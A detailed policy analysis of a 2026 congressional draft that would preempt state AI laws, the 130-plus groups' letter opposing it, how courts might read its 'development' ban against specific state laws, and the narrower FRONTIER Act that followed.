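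"Only" is too strong for a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can also check the chatbot's output. It is much closer to the truth for models that people download and run on their own devices, where the developer can't see what they produce. The National Association of Attorneys General cites security researchers who found hundreds of cases in which someone had removed the safeguards from such models. Another of the signers' examples, software that denies loans because of race, is weaker because the draft preserved general civil rights laws, so a state could still have sued the lender.

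The signers concluded from this that companies would challenge almost any state AI law, from rules for self-driving cars to bans on AI replicas of performers, and that the cost of the lawsuits would deter attorneys general from enforcing these laws.

The signers ended by asking Congress to "set a strong federal floor" and let the states build on it. But they also wrote that Congress had "no business" removing state laws until it offered "far stronger protections" in each area those laws cover. A federal floor would leave stricter state laws in place, so this second demand looks like a fallback position. It suggests that some signers might have accepted preemption in exchange for strong enough federal protections. Two weeks earlier, Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI signed the letter, had asked for less, requiring only that a national standard protect as much as it preempts.

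### The signers

The list has 138 entries. One is an individual legislator, two are the chambers of Minnesota's legislature, and three are local branches of unions whose national organisations also signed. Excluding these six leaves 132, so the organisers' figure of "130+" is fair. The counts below are approximate because some groups fit more than one description.

About 17 signers were unions or other workers' groups, including the SEIU, the public employees' union AFSCME, the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and the American Federation of Teachers. AFSCME's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), a resolution that its executive board submitted to the union's August convention, complains that officials use AI as an excuse to cut public jobs and that employers avoid bargaining over AI by calling its use a management right. In a statement on Trump's December 2025 order, CWA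 defended state laws that protect "our jobs and our privacy" and asked for a say in how AI is "developed and used". The SEIU had joined these unions in signing the spring letter on workers' rights that the Economic Policy Institute published. Its signers warned that a narrow or rigid federal law would leave workers exposed to new tools and practices.

Most of these concerns are about how employers use AI, which the draft would have left to the states. The half-dozen consumer groups were also concerned mostly with matters the draft would have left to the states. The Consumer Federation of America wanted Congress to work instead on privacy, AI-generated scams, liability for dangerous chatbots, and surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to decide what to charge each customer. Laws on these subjects mostly apply to finished products and the companies that use them.

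The largest group, with about 30 entries, was organisations for children, parents, and survivors of abuse and trafficking. They wanted to protect very new state laws. Common Sense Media (2026), a children's media organisation, had campaigned for more than a year for a bill on children and chatbots, which New York's legislature had passed by 5 June. The organisation's founder, James Steyer, had already accepted the idea of a federal floor in its *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026), but wanted states to stay free to add to it because they "move far more quickly than Congress".

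The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) also signed. NCOSE (2025) had warned that chatbots and deepfake pornography were already being used to exploit children and adults. It also had reasons to fear preemption that had little to do with AI models. NCOSE's *The Threat to Erase State AI & Online Safety Laws is Imminent*, written in December 2025, counts 11 House bills on children's online safety that would have overridden related state laws.

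The 16 or so artists' groups, such as the Songwriters Guild of America and the National Association of Voice Actors, had a more direct interest in how companies develop models. Entertainers worry about AI copies of themselves, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reports that unions were bargaining over members' names, images and likenesses. But artists also want to know whether companies have trained models on their work. A California law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would override that law.

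About nine environmental groups, including the Center for Biological Diversity and Food & Water Watch, signed for less obvious reasons. Their most likely concern is data centres, which use large amounts of electricity and water, but the signers did not mention them in the letter, and section 121 would not have stopped states from regulating them. However, the draft ordered a study of federal rules that "unduly burden AI infrastructure", including energy, and an environmental group might reasonably have expected the study to recommend weaker rules.

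Some of the 20 or so technology critics on the list see AI and data centres as one issue. AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* argues that states should regulate them together, because new data centres speed up the spread of systems that give more power to "bosses, landlords, and corporations". Civil rights, disability, women's and faith groups made up much of the rest of the list.

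#### Minnesota's legislature

The entries for the "Minnesota House of Representatives" and the "Minnesota State Senate" give no members' names. A chamber would normally take such a position by a vote, and Demand Progress reported none. Its press release calls the signers "civil society groups" and does not mention a legislature, though a legislature would have been the most newsworthy signer. Perhaps one or more members or staff filled in a sign-up form and gave their chamber as their organisation. Thirteen other entries are just web addresses, which suggests that nobody edited the list much.

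Some Minnesota legislators opposed the draft. State senators Jim Abeler, Lindsey Port and Erin Maye Quade signed the letter of 16 June that Americans for Responsible Innovation organised. Kristin Bahner also signed it. The organisers listed her under Maine, but *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, by Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, identifies her as a Minnesota representative. These signatures do not show who made the entries on the 18 June list, or that either chamber took a position. The only legislator named on that list is Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative who had also signed the earlier letter.

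### The evidence of harm

The signers wrote that the harms of AI "are already in the record" and cited sources for each kind. Some of the sources are old, and some don't quite support the claim.

The signers' most recent evidence concerned chatbots and minors. They cited a CNBC report from August 2025 that Meta was changing how its chatbots respond to teenagers as the Senate began an inquiry, after Reuters reviewed the company's internal content standards. They also cited a CNN report from January 2026 that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health harm. Both reports show that companies took the problem seriously. The signers stated as fact that chatbots had "pushed minors toward suicide", but a settlement does not establish that a chatbot caused a death.

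On deepfakes, they claimed that people had used image generators against "thousands of women and girls". They also said that 96% of deepfake models and about 99% of deepfake pornography videos target women. These figures don't measure how many victims there are, and the second dates from 2023. Roughly 15% of American high school students knew of a sexual deepfake involving someone at their school, which is a better indication of scale, though many of them may have been thinking of the same victim.

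The letter could have cited stronger evidence. The National Association of Attorneys General says that users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced an estimated three million sexualised images in eleven days between December 2025 and January 2026, including about 23,000 of children. It also says that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 400,000 in 2025. The increase probably overstates the growth in abuse, because companies were also reporting more. OpenAI, for example, sent about 80 times as many reports in one period of 2025 as in the same period a year earlier. Even so, the centre considered more than 182,000 of the 2025 reports actionable.

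The signers' oldest evidence was for their claim that AI "is already producing biased outcomes" in hiring. They cited a 2018 Reuters article about an Amazon recruiting tool that was biased against women. Amazon had scrapped the tool, so it is poor evidence of what employers were doing in 2026.

For medicine, they cited a 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, which examined software that selected patients for extra care. The software used patients' predicted costs as a substitute for how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software rated the Black patients as healthier.

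This study is old too, but it supports the case against section 121 better than the signers' newer examples do. The bias came from what the developers chose to predict, and the draft counted setting a model's training goals as part of development. A state therefore could not have barred developers of medical models from using cost in this way. It could still have enforced general discrimination law, but only after someone noticed the bias.

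On cyberattacks and weapons, the signers again cited the AI companies' safety frameworks. A framework describes how a company will test for a danger and respond to it, which is evidence that the company takes the risk seriously but not that the harm has happened.

Finally, the signers cited a 2023 letter to Congress from 54 attorneys general. That letter concerned the sexual exploitation of children and led to a bill for an expert commission, but the bill did not become law.

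### The press release

Demand Progress said in a press release that the Act "would impose a federal ban preventing states from regulating AI" and would "effectively kill" state safeguards. The letter has a similar phrase, "a federal ban on state regulation of AI", but its signers then acknowledged the distinction between development and deployment and argued against it. The release omits the distinction, so a reporter who read only that would not have known that the ban's reach was disputed.

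The short version spread quickly. MLex's *Consumer groups warn against US Congress killing state AI enforcement* (2026) repeated it the same day, attributing it to the groups. Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR Joins 130+ Groups Opposing Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2026) used it to explain why the organisation had signed. Not every opponent overstated the ban. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft "disastrous" but correctly described the ban as applying to laws "specifically regulating the development of artificial intelligence models".

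In the press release, Colin McGlynn accused the sponsors of giving technology executives what they "desire most". McGlynn listed AI that flirts with children, pornographic deepfakes, and life-or-death decisions about health, jobs and the military, and called state laws "the only legal safeguards we have against these threats". Federal law already covered some deepfakes, and DLA Piper expected state laws on companion chatbots to survive. The draft also left states free to regulate how hospitals and employers use AI. The military answers to the federal government, so state laws could do little about its use of AI with or without the draft.

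For three years, section 121 as written would have barred states only from making or enforcing rules specifically about how companies develop AI models. It would have left in place their laws on using and deploying AI.

The broader summary is accurate only if the signers were right that courts would interpret "development" very widely, or that states would give up rather than pay for the lawsuits. Trahan's office gave them some support by listing part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video among the laws that the draft would override, even though a watermark is a feature of a finished product's output.

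## Which state laws would have been caught

How broadly courts would have interpreted "development" depends on how companies make AI models safe and how judges read preemption clauses. The signers of the June letter made a confident claim about the companies' safety work but said little about how judges would rule. They did name particular laws, though, and most are short enough to compare with section 121 almost word by word.

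### The argument in steps

Demand Progress and the other signers put their central argument into a single paragraph. Written out in steps, it runs:

1. A company can stop a model from doing something dangerous only by training it not to.
2. A company can therefore obey a state rule on what a model may do only by changing how it trains the model.
3. A law that a company can obey only by changing its training regulates development.
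4. Section 121 would therefore have barred almost any state rule on how AI behaves.

The signers give evidence for their claim about training, but they hardly defend their legal claim that a rule on behaviour "can be recast" as a rule on development. A company's lawyers could have tried that argument. But section 121 covered only laws "specifically regulating" development, so the lawyers would also have had to show that the state law regulated development specifically.

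ARI makes the same argument by distinguishing developers, who control the training data and the weights, from deployers, who turn a finished model into a product. Deployers have no access to the data or the weights, so they cannot fix a biased or dangerous model. ARI concludes that laws on hiring, children's safety, artists' rights and catastrophic risk all have to cover developers to work.

ARI concedes that states could still ban employers from using AI in hiring, which it calls a blunt and unlikely step. New York City already has a milder rule, which requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. A rule like that applies to the employer, who can buy another tool if the current one does badly in the audit.

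Section 121 would have blocked only some state laws on social media feeds, which ARI gave as an example. A feed usually uses a trained model to rank posts, and the section counted setting a model's training objectives as development. A state therefore could not have told a company to stop training its ranking model to maximise the time children spend online, but it could still have barred the company from showing children a feed ranked that way.

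### Whether training is the only way

The companies' safety frameworks, which the signers cite as evidence, only partly support the claim about training. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, which the signers link to, lists monitoring users and restricting access as safeguards alongside training a model to refuse. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, lists the filtering and detection of misuse alongside safety training.

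Anthropic's practice is the clearest counterexample, because it involves biological weapons, the signers' own example. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with such weapons. In tests that Anthropic had published that February, 86% of 10,000 attempts to trick a model without classifiers succeeded. Adding classifiers reduced that to 4.4%, so they blocked most of the attempts that the model's training had failed to stop.

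A classifier used as a filter is itself an AI model that somebody has to train. The signers could have argued that even a law companies meet with filters therefore forces them to develop a model. That argument proves little, since a company can buy a filter that another firm has already released, and a law that never mentions filters hardly regulates their development "specifically".

The claim about training is strongest for downloadable models, whose users can remove a filter, and for laws that demand near-perfect behaviour. A filter that stops 95% of attacks is useful, but it doesn't satisfy a law under which a single failure is a violation.

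### How courts read such clauses

*National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) supports the legal step in the signers' argument. California had told slaughterhouses what to do with animals that could no longer walk and had banned the sale of their meat. Federal law barred states from adding requirements for slaughterhouse operations, so California defended the sales ban as a rule about commerce. All nine justices rejected this defense, writing that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, they reasoned, any state could regulate slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat that wasn't produced the way the state wanted.

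The Court did not rule out every sales restriction. It distinguished California's law, which regulated how slaughterhouse workers treat animals, from state bans on slaughtering horses for food, which keep a kind of animal out of slaughterhouses altogether.

In *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2004), eight justices held that a rule for buyers can be a "standard" under the Clean Air Act, which forbids states to adopt "any standard relating to the control of emissions from new motor vehicles". The air quality agency for the Los Angeles area had ordered the operators of buses, taxis and other fleets to buy cleaner vehicles, and argued that this was a rule for buyers, not manufacturers. The justices reasoned that a manufacturer's right to sell a vehicle means little if nobody may buy it. They sent the case back for the lower courts to decide which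 of the fleet rules could survive.

AI companies would have quoted both decisions to argue that California cannot regulate training by regulating chatbots, just as it cannot regulate slaughter by regulating meat. Bullock expects courts to accept much of this argument.

*Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), by contrast, supports the states. Virginia had banned uranium mining. Federal law leaves mining on private land to the states but puts the later processing of the ore under federal control, and a mining company argued that Virginia's real worry was radiation from the processing. The Court upheld the ban by six votes to three. Three of the six refused to search for the legislators' hidden motives. The other three reasoned that a state may regulate a stage under its control even if this affects a later, federally controlled one. A state could have made the same argument for regulating deployment.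 The parallel is imperfect because the uranium case involved implied preemption, while section 121 would have been an express ban.

#### What the exception for distribution changes

The draft's exception for deployment listed the "distribution, offering, or use" of AI products, which makes the older cases much less useful to companies. The Clean Air Act lets states regulate the use only of vehicles already registered, so it did not protect rules on buying new ones. If Congress had also let states regulate the sale of new vehicles, the fleet rules would probably have survived. The federal meat law also did not explicitly protect state rules on selling meat.

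Courts also try to give every part of a statute some effect. If any law that influenced training counted as a law on development, the exception would have protected very little. Out of Control, the blog that answered Bullock, makes the related argument that a state regulating deployment is following the draft's design, not evading it.

The exception might not have saved a ban on selling models that had failed a safety test. But it was written to protect laws that describe a product, such as a ban on selling chatbots that give children sexual content, even if a company might choose to comply by training its model differently.

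### The laws one by one

Most of the laws at issue describe a product or its use.

| Law | What it regulates | Likely result under section 121 |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Publishing details of training data | Mostly barred |
| California SB 942 | Marking AI-generated images, audio and video | Mostly kept |
| Self-driving laws in Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and Kentucky | Which vehicles may use public roads | Kept |
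| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Copying people's voices and distributing tools to do so | Kept |
| California AB 1836 | Digital copies of dead performers | Kept |
| Arkansas HB 1071 | AI copies of a person's voice or likeness | Kept |
| California AB 1064 (vetoed) | Offering risky companion chatbots to children | Probably kept |

#### Training data

The sponsors had conceded that the draft would override California's AB 2013. *Civil Code section 3111*, which contains the law's main duty, requires the developer of a generative AI system to publish documentation "regarding the data used by the developer to train" it. The developer must do this before making the system available to Californians. The documentation must cover twelve topics, including the sources of the data, whether it contains copyrighted work or personal information, and when the developer collected it.

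California's best defence would have been that AB 2013 requires a description of a product on the market, like the ingredients list on packaged food, and doesn't tell anyone how to train a model. Releasing the product triggers the duty. A company would have answered that all twelve topics the description must cover concern what it did before release, and that the law applies to it because it trained a model. The company has the better argument. Bullock and *Out of Control* disagree about most of section 121, but both conclude that the section reached AB 2013.

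Even so, part of AB 2013 might have survived. According to the full text in *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, "developer" includes anyone who designs or codes an AI system for the public, and "train" includes testing and validating. A startup that rents a finished model and tests its own app with sample questions may therefore have to describe those questions. Section 121 would not have protected the startup, because somebody else had already deployed the model. The sponsors presented the end of AB 2013 as relief for startups, but some might have had to keep complying.

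#### Watermarks

SB 942, which took effect in August 2026, applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, such a company "shall include a latent disclosure" in the images, video and audio its system creates. This is a hidden mark that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation. The company must also give users the option of adding a visible label.

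The best argument for preemption comes from the requirement that the mark be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that people can strip provenance metadata, which is attached to a file and records its origin. A company might have argued that only a watermark built into the model would last.

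California's reply is stronger. The duty applies to content that a product creates for its users, and ordinary software can add an invisible watermark to a finished image. The exception for the use of AI products seems to cover this duty. Downloadable models are harder because a user can skip any separate marking step, so the company may have to train the watermark into the weights.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan said the draft would override only part of SB 942, but did not say which part. It explained that the draft called for voluntary federal standards "in lieu of" compulsory marking. But a voluntary standard does not normally cancel a state duty, and section 121 did not mention watermarks. The sponsors may have given up more of SB 942 than their text required. A company would have quoted their reading, but a judge would not have had to accept it.

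#### Self-driving cars

The signers warn that the draft threatened laws that require driverless cars to be able to obey traffic rules and stop safely if their systems fail. Kansas Legislature's *Operation of driverless-capable vehicle* (2023) and Kentucky Legislature's *Use of fully autonomous vehicle permissible* allow driverless cars on public roads if they meet these conditions. Iowa Legislature's *321.515 Operation* does the same and adds that the driving system "shall be designed to operate" in compliance with traffic law.

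Arkansas's law is weaker than the signers suggest. They write that it requires a car to be able to cross railway lines safely, but the Arkansas Legislature's *Ark. Code § 27-51-2002* calls for the company to provide a "statement acknowledging" that its vehicle can do so, where this applies. The state's stronger controls are in the Arkansas Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Rules*, which require a human operator in the car for the first six months and let the department's director withdraw approval "at any time for any reason".

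The states would have had a much stronger argument than a company challenging these laws. Every one of the laws concerns the use of a product, a vehicle on public roads. None of them mentions training, and a carmaker can meet their conditions in other ways, such as with better sensors, maps, brakes or hand-written rules. The company would have said that a driving system relies on trained models, which learn to recognise a red light or a level crossing before the car goes on sale. Its best evidence would have been the word "designed" in Iowa's law.

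Companies would also have had little reason to sue. These laws let them put driverless cars on the road, and a company that challenged the conditions would have risked losing that permission. *AV compliance is still a state by state slog for now*, a survey by the law firm FBT Gibbons, finds similar conditions in most of the states that expressly allow driverless cars. If section 121 had reached these conditions, it would have disrupted an arrangement the industry depends on.

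#### Copies of voices and faces

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects people against unauthorised copies of their voices. It also imposes liability on anyone who "distributes, transmits, or otherwise makes available" a tool whose primary purpose is to produce such copies. ARI argues that rules like this have to cover how models are developed, because a company can keep a model from imitating a singer only by training it not to or by removing the singer's recordings from its training data.

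Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, uses Tennessee's ELVIS Act to show that the usual exemption for generally applicable laws is unclear. The Act's wording is general, covering copying by any technological means, but the state passed it because of AI. Bullock doubts that anyone can predict whether a court would classify it as generally applicable.

Section 121's exception for deployment would probably have protected the ELVIS Act even if a court had refused to call it a general law. The draft defined deployment as making a model "available for use", which is nearly what the ELVIS Act says about tools, and the Act imposes liability only after development, as the draft defined it, has ended. The Act's primary-purpose test also excludes a general-purpose chatbot that can imitate a singer among many other things.

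California's AB 1836 is an easier case. It makes anyone liable who "produces, distributes, or makes available" a digital replica of a dead performer in a film or recording without the rights holders' consent. A film studio can break this law without training a model. Arkansas's HB 1071 extends the state's existing law on the commercial use of a person's identity to AI-made copies. Neither law dictates what a developer puts in a dataset. A company could have argued that both discourage developers from training on famous people's work, but copyright law also does this.

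#### The vetoed chatbot bill

AB 1064 is the signers' best example, although Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. The bill would have barred companies from making a companion chatbot available to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or engaging in sexual conversation.

The phrase "not foreseeably capable" set a very high standard. A company could hardly have known that it met the standard without testing the model before release, and section 121 counted deciding whether a model meets safety thresholds as development. If tests had shown that filters sometimes failed, the company would have had to retrain the model or keep children from using it.

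However, a company could have complied lawfully by keeping its product from children, which requires no training. Newsom vetoed the bill partly because he thought it might lead to a total ban on minors using such products. A law that restricts who may use a product is closer to the horse cases than to California's rules for slaughterhouses. The bill also applied to companies that rent their models from others and could not have retrained them. The state would probably have won, though this is less certain than for the laws on cars or voices.

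The signers say that with this bill the industry was "already running the play". Their evidence is a blog post from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which said companies would have to "modify how their underlying models are trained and evaluated". The post argued that the bill was probably unconstitutional. The post shows that a critic connected the rule to training, but no preemption clause existed yet for anyone to use.

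The chatbot laws that states did pass mostly require less. Bullock lists Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act among those that the draft might have barred. *Out of Control* replies that the Act requires operators to tell users they are talking to a machine, respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and provide safety settings for minors. Companies can do this without changing the model. The Act also shields a model's developer from liability when another company's chatbot breaks the law, which makes it very hard to call the Act a regulation of model development.

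#### Examples the signers missed

Some of the laws Bullock lists would have been better examples for the signers than the ones they chose. Texas's AI law, TRAIGA, forbids people to develop an AI system with the intent to produce sexual images of children or illegal deepfakes. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have blocked this rule. *Out of Control* disagrees, because TRAIGA regulates AI systems, which include much more than models, and because Texas cannot seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed.

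Each of them is right about some cases. Section 121 would not have applied to someone who built an abusive image generator around another company's released model. But if someone trains a new model for that purpose, Texas's ban on developing it falls within the draft's definition, and the delay in penalties does not change what the law forbids. Texas could still have punished distribution, and general laws on child sexual abuse material would have remained in force.

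Colorado's SB 189, which replaced the state's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, would probably also have survived in part. It places duties on developers of tools that help make decisions about people, and most of those developers do not train models. Some California privacy rules were at greater risk. They apply to businesses that use personal information to train decision-making tools, and *Out of Control* concedes that the draft arguably reached these rules.

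### Whether lawsuits would have made states give up

The signers' last argument is that preemption "does not have to win in court to win", because the cost of litigation could be enough to deter an attorney general. This argument does not require them to be right about any of these laws.

Colorado offers some support, because xAI's lawsuit led to the suspension of the state's 2024 law without a judge finding anything wrong with it. The court's order protected companies from penalties for any violations until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

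In the joint motion that StateScoop quotes, Colorado and the other parties cited the chance that the legislature would soon replace or amend the law, not cost. The legislature had already postponed the law once, under pressure from business, and it replaced the law that spring. Colorado was already backing away from the law, though the lawsuit may have sped that up.

California behaved differently when the same company sued over AB 2013. In December 2025, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The state fought the case. In early March a federal judge refused to suspend the law, criticising the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. The company appealed,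 and the appeals court heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

California also gave up on a law after losing in court. The law required social media companies to report on how they moderate content, and X, Musk's social network, sued. An appeals court sided with X in 2024, and the next year the state agreed to stop enforcing the main parts of the law and to pay about $345,000 of X's legal fees. California can easily afford that, but a smaller state might hesitate to risk it.

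None of these cases shows a state abandoning a law that it would probably have defended successfully in court. That is weak evidence against the signers, because an attorney general who decides not to sue seldom announces it. Legislators, at least, were not much deterred when Trump ordered a task force to sue states over their AI laws. They kept passing new ones, only slightly more slowly than the year before.

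The California case also shows how much would have depended on the first few months of a lawsuit. Eleven months after xAI sued, the courts were still considering whether to suspend AB 2013 while the main case went on. Section 121 would have lasted only three years, so a state whose law was suspended early in that period could have won the case and still been unable to enforce the law for most of that time. If the judge had refused to suspend the law, as in California, the state could have kept enforcing it while the company paid to continue the lawsuit.

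Judges suspend a law at this stage only if the challenger seems likely to win, so the weak claims against self-driving laws would have caused little delay. Chatbot laws with strict safety standards were more vulnerable because a company could have made a serious argument about training. The draft's untested wording would have made the cost of defending those laws hard to predict.

The signers worried about attorneys general, but performers and their families, who can sue under the ELVIS Act and AB 1836 themselves, would have faced the same problem with less money. A singer suing an AI company for copying her voice would probably have defeated a preemption defence, but would have had to pay a lawyer to do it.

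## The FRONTIER Act and the fate of preemption, July to December 2026

Five weeks after the letter, Obernolte and Trahan dropped the general ban on state laws about model development. On 23 July, they and the four colleagues who had joined them in June introduced H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. The bill would still override some state laws, mainly those requiring safety disclosures, audits and incident reports from frontier developers, but it would leave in place most of the laws that the letter's signers had worried about.

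### What the sponsors kept, dropped and added

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is 74 pages long, compared with 269 for the June draft. The sponsors kept the core of the draft's first title. The larger developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and every frontier developer would have to report on new models and serious incidents. Licensed auditors, who would still be immune from most lawsuits, would check the biggest companies. State attorneys general could still opt in and sue for fines of up to $1 million a day.

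The FRONTIER Act dropped most of the June draft's other provisions. The summary by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists nine sections, none of them on the workforce, education or research. The bill also omits the voluntary testing programme and the study of content moderation, both of which the Future of Privacy Forum had picked out in the June draft, along with the federal protection for whistleblowers and the section authorising money for CAISI. Congress would have to pass the support for workforce training and AI literacy separately, as the signers of the June letter had suggested.

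The June draft sorted developers by their revenue in the previous year. The new bill sorts them by their revenue and their spending on AI development over three years, and a company has to pass both tests to enter a higher tier.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Reports on new models and serious incidents |
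| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a published framework and a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also ongoing assessment by an IVO |

The lowest tier covers well-funded laboratories with little revenue, which the June draft missed. But the top tier leaves out some companies that the draft would have covered. A developer with $1 billion in annual revenue would have needed an IVO under the draft. Under H.R. 9925, its three-year revenue of $3 billion is too low for the top tier, so it would need only the yearly audit. In that audit, an outside firm checks whether the company has followed its own framework, but only an IVO would judge whether the framework is good enough.

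Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs and write the rules, taking over the main tasks that the draft had given to CAISI. The Act would also require minimum standards for safety frameworks to be set within 180 days, whereas the draft only authorised them. These standards would make it harder for a company to comply by publishing a page of generalities.

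The Under Secretary could also raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. This could become a serious limitation as training becomes more efficient, because a developer could then build an equally dangerous model with less computing power. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider such efficiency gains, which would normally be a reason to lower the computing threshold.

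The sponsors made several smaller changes to the safety duties:

- Large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The draft had only set up a channel for such reports.
- Very large developers would have to publish their IVO's assessment reports, with redactions, within 30 days. Under the draft the public would have seen only aggregate findings.
- Catastrophic harm would have to come from a single incident, as in the three state laws.
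- The failure of a safety measure would no longer count as a reportable incident by itself.

One remaining weakness was that a large developer could loosen its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish its reasons. The minimum standards would limit these changes, but how much would depend on how strictly the Under Secretary wrote them.

### Emergency orders

The largest addition is section 8, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary.

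The secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To keep the restriction in place, the secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. The secretary could renew the final order only by making a new finding.

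Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order. If the company waits until the last day, the secretary has until 10 April to decide, and five more days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. During those six weeks, no court can suspend the order unless the company argues that the law itself is unconstitutional. After a final order, the company can go to the federal district court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it.

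Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also normally cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its output, so a company could not avoid the order by renaming the model.

Demand Progress and its co-signers had complained that the June draft would not keep a single dangerous product off the market. Section 8 addresses that complaint, but only for catastrophic risks.

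It is less clear how early the secretary could step in. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material risk of harm. Read literally, this definition means that a model that could foreseeably help someone build a biological weapon already presents an imminent risk, even if nobody has tried. A company would argue that "imminent" must require more than that.

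Section 8 would also limit the federal government, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would have mattered in June, when the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5. But an administration might avoid section 8 by citing a different reason, such as espionage. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the actual reason.

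### A narrower ban with no end date

Section 121 of the June draft would have barred states from specifically regulating the development of any AI model. Section 9 of H.R. 9925 bars them from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits related to that risk, and incident reports. Trahan's office says this matches preemption to the functions the federal law would take over, and that the clause is aimed at state frontier laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

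Section 9 removes the June letter's central argument, which was that states could not regulate how AI behaves without regulating how companies train it. The section does not bar a state rule just because it forces a company to retrain its model. A company challenging the rule would have to show that the rule concerned disclosure, auditing or incident reporting.

Section 9 also expressly protects state laws on AI harms to children, state agencies' own use of AI, and general laws that do not target AI developers. The exception for children matters most politically, because groups for children, parents and abuse survivors had formed the largest part of the June coalition.

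The new clause, section 9, goes further than the old one in one respect. It has no expiry date, whereas section 121 would have expired after three years. A state that wanted to require more disclosure from frontier developers than Congress did would have to wait for Congress to change the law.

Section 9 would also take effect as soon as the bill became law, although companies would have up to a year to publish their frameworks. The June draft had the same gap. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supported the FRONTIER Act, asked its sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready.

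#### The word "new"

The bill does not define what counts as a new obligation, which is the hardest question about section 9. If "new" means created after the bill becomes law, California could keep enforcing SB 53, which has been law since 2025, and only future state laws would be at risk. If it means additional to the federal duties, California could enforce only the parts of SB 53 that match the federal law. Trahan's office clearly had existing laws in mind, since it named three of them. But a judge would start from the text, and the ban on enforcing state rules makes the first reading less natural but still possible.

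SB 53's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive on either reading, because Section 9 covers disclosures and reports by developers, not by their employees. This would partly reassure the groups that had defended state whistleblower laws in December 2025, although employees in most states would have lost the federal protection in the June draft.

Three laws show how much the change of wording matters:

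| Law | Under section 121 | Under section 9 |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 (training data) | Mostly barred | Probably kept |
| California SB 53 (frontier safety) | Mostly barred | Depends on the meaning of "new" |
| Iowa's self-driving law | Kept | Kept |

Section 9 covers disclosures about training only where they relate to catastrophic risk. AB 2013 requires disclosures on matters such as copyright and personal information, so it falls outside the clause. This was probably the bill's most valuable change for the artists' groups that had signed the letter.

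Section 9 also removes most of the remaining doubt about Iowa's conditions for driverless cars, because a company could no longer argue that the word "designed" made them a rule on model development. The conditions do not require carmakers to disclose or audit anything about catastrophic risk.

#### What the drafters may have missed

The part of section 9 on incident reports is wider than its heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting". It covers a developer's reports to any government body of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", even if the model is not a frontier model and the incident is not catastrophic. It could therefore cover a state order that companies building self-driving cars report every crash, since such a company has trained an AI model and a crash is a safety incident. The state would reply that it is regulating the use of a vehicle, which section 9 allows,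 but that exception does not apply if the state imposes obligations on developers over how they evaluate or release models. The sponsors could fix this by adding the word "catastrophic".

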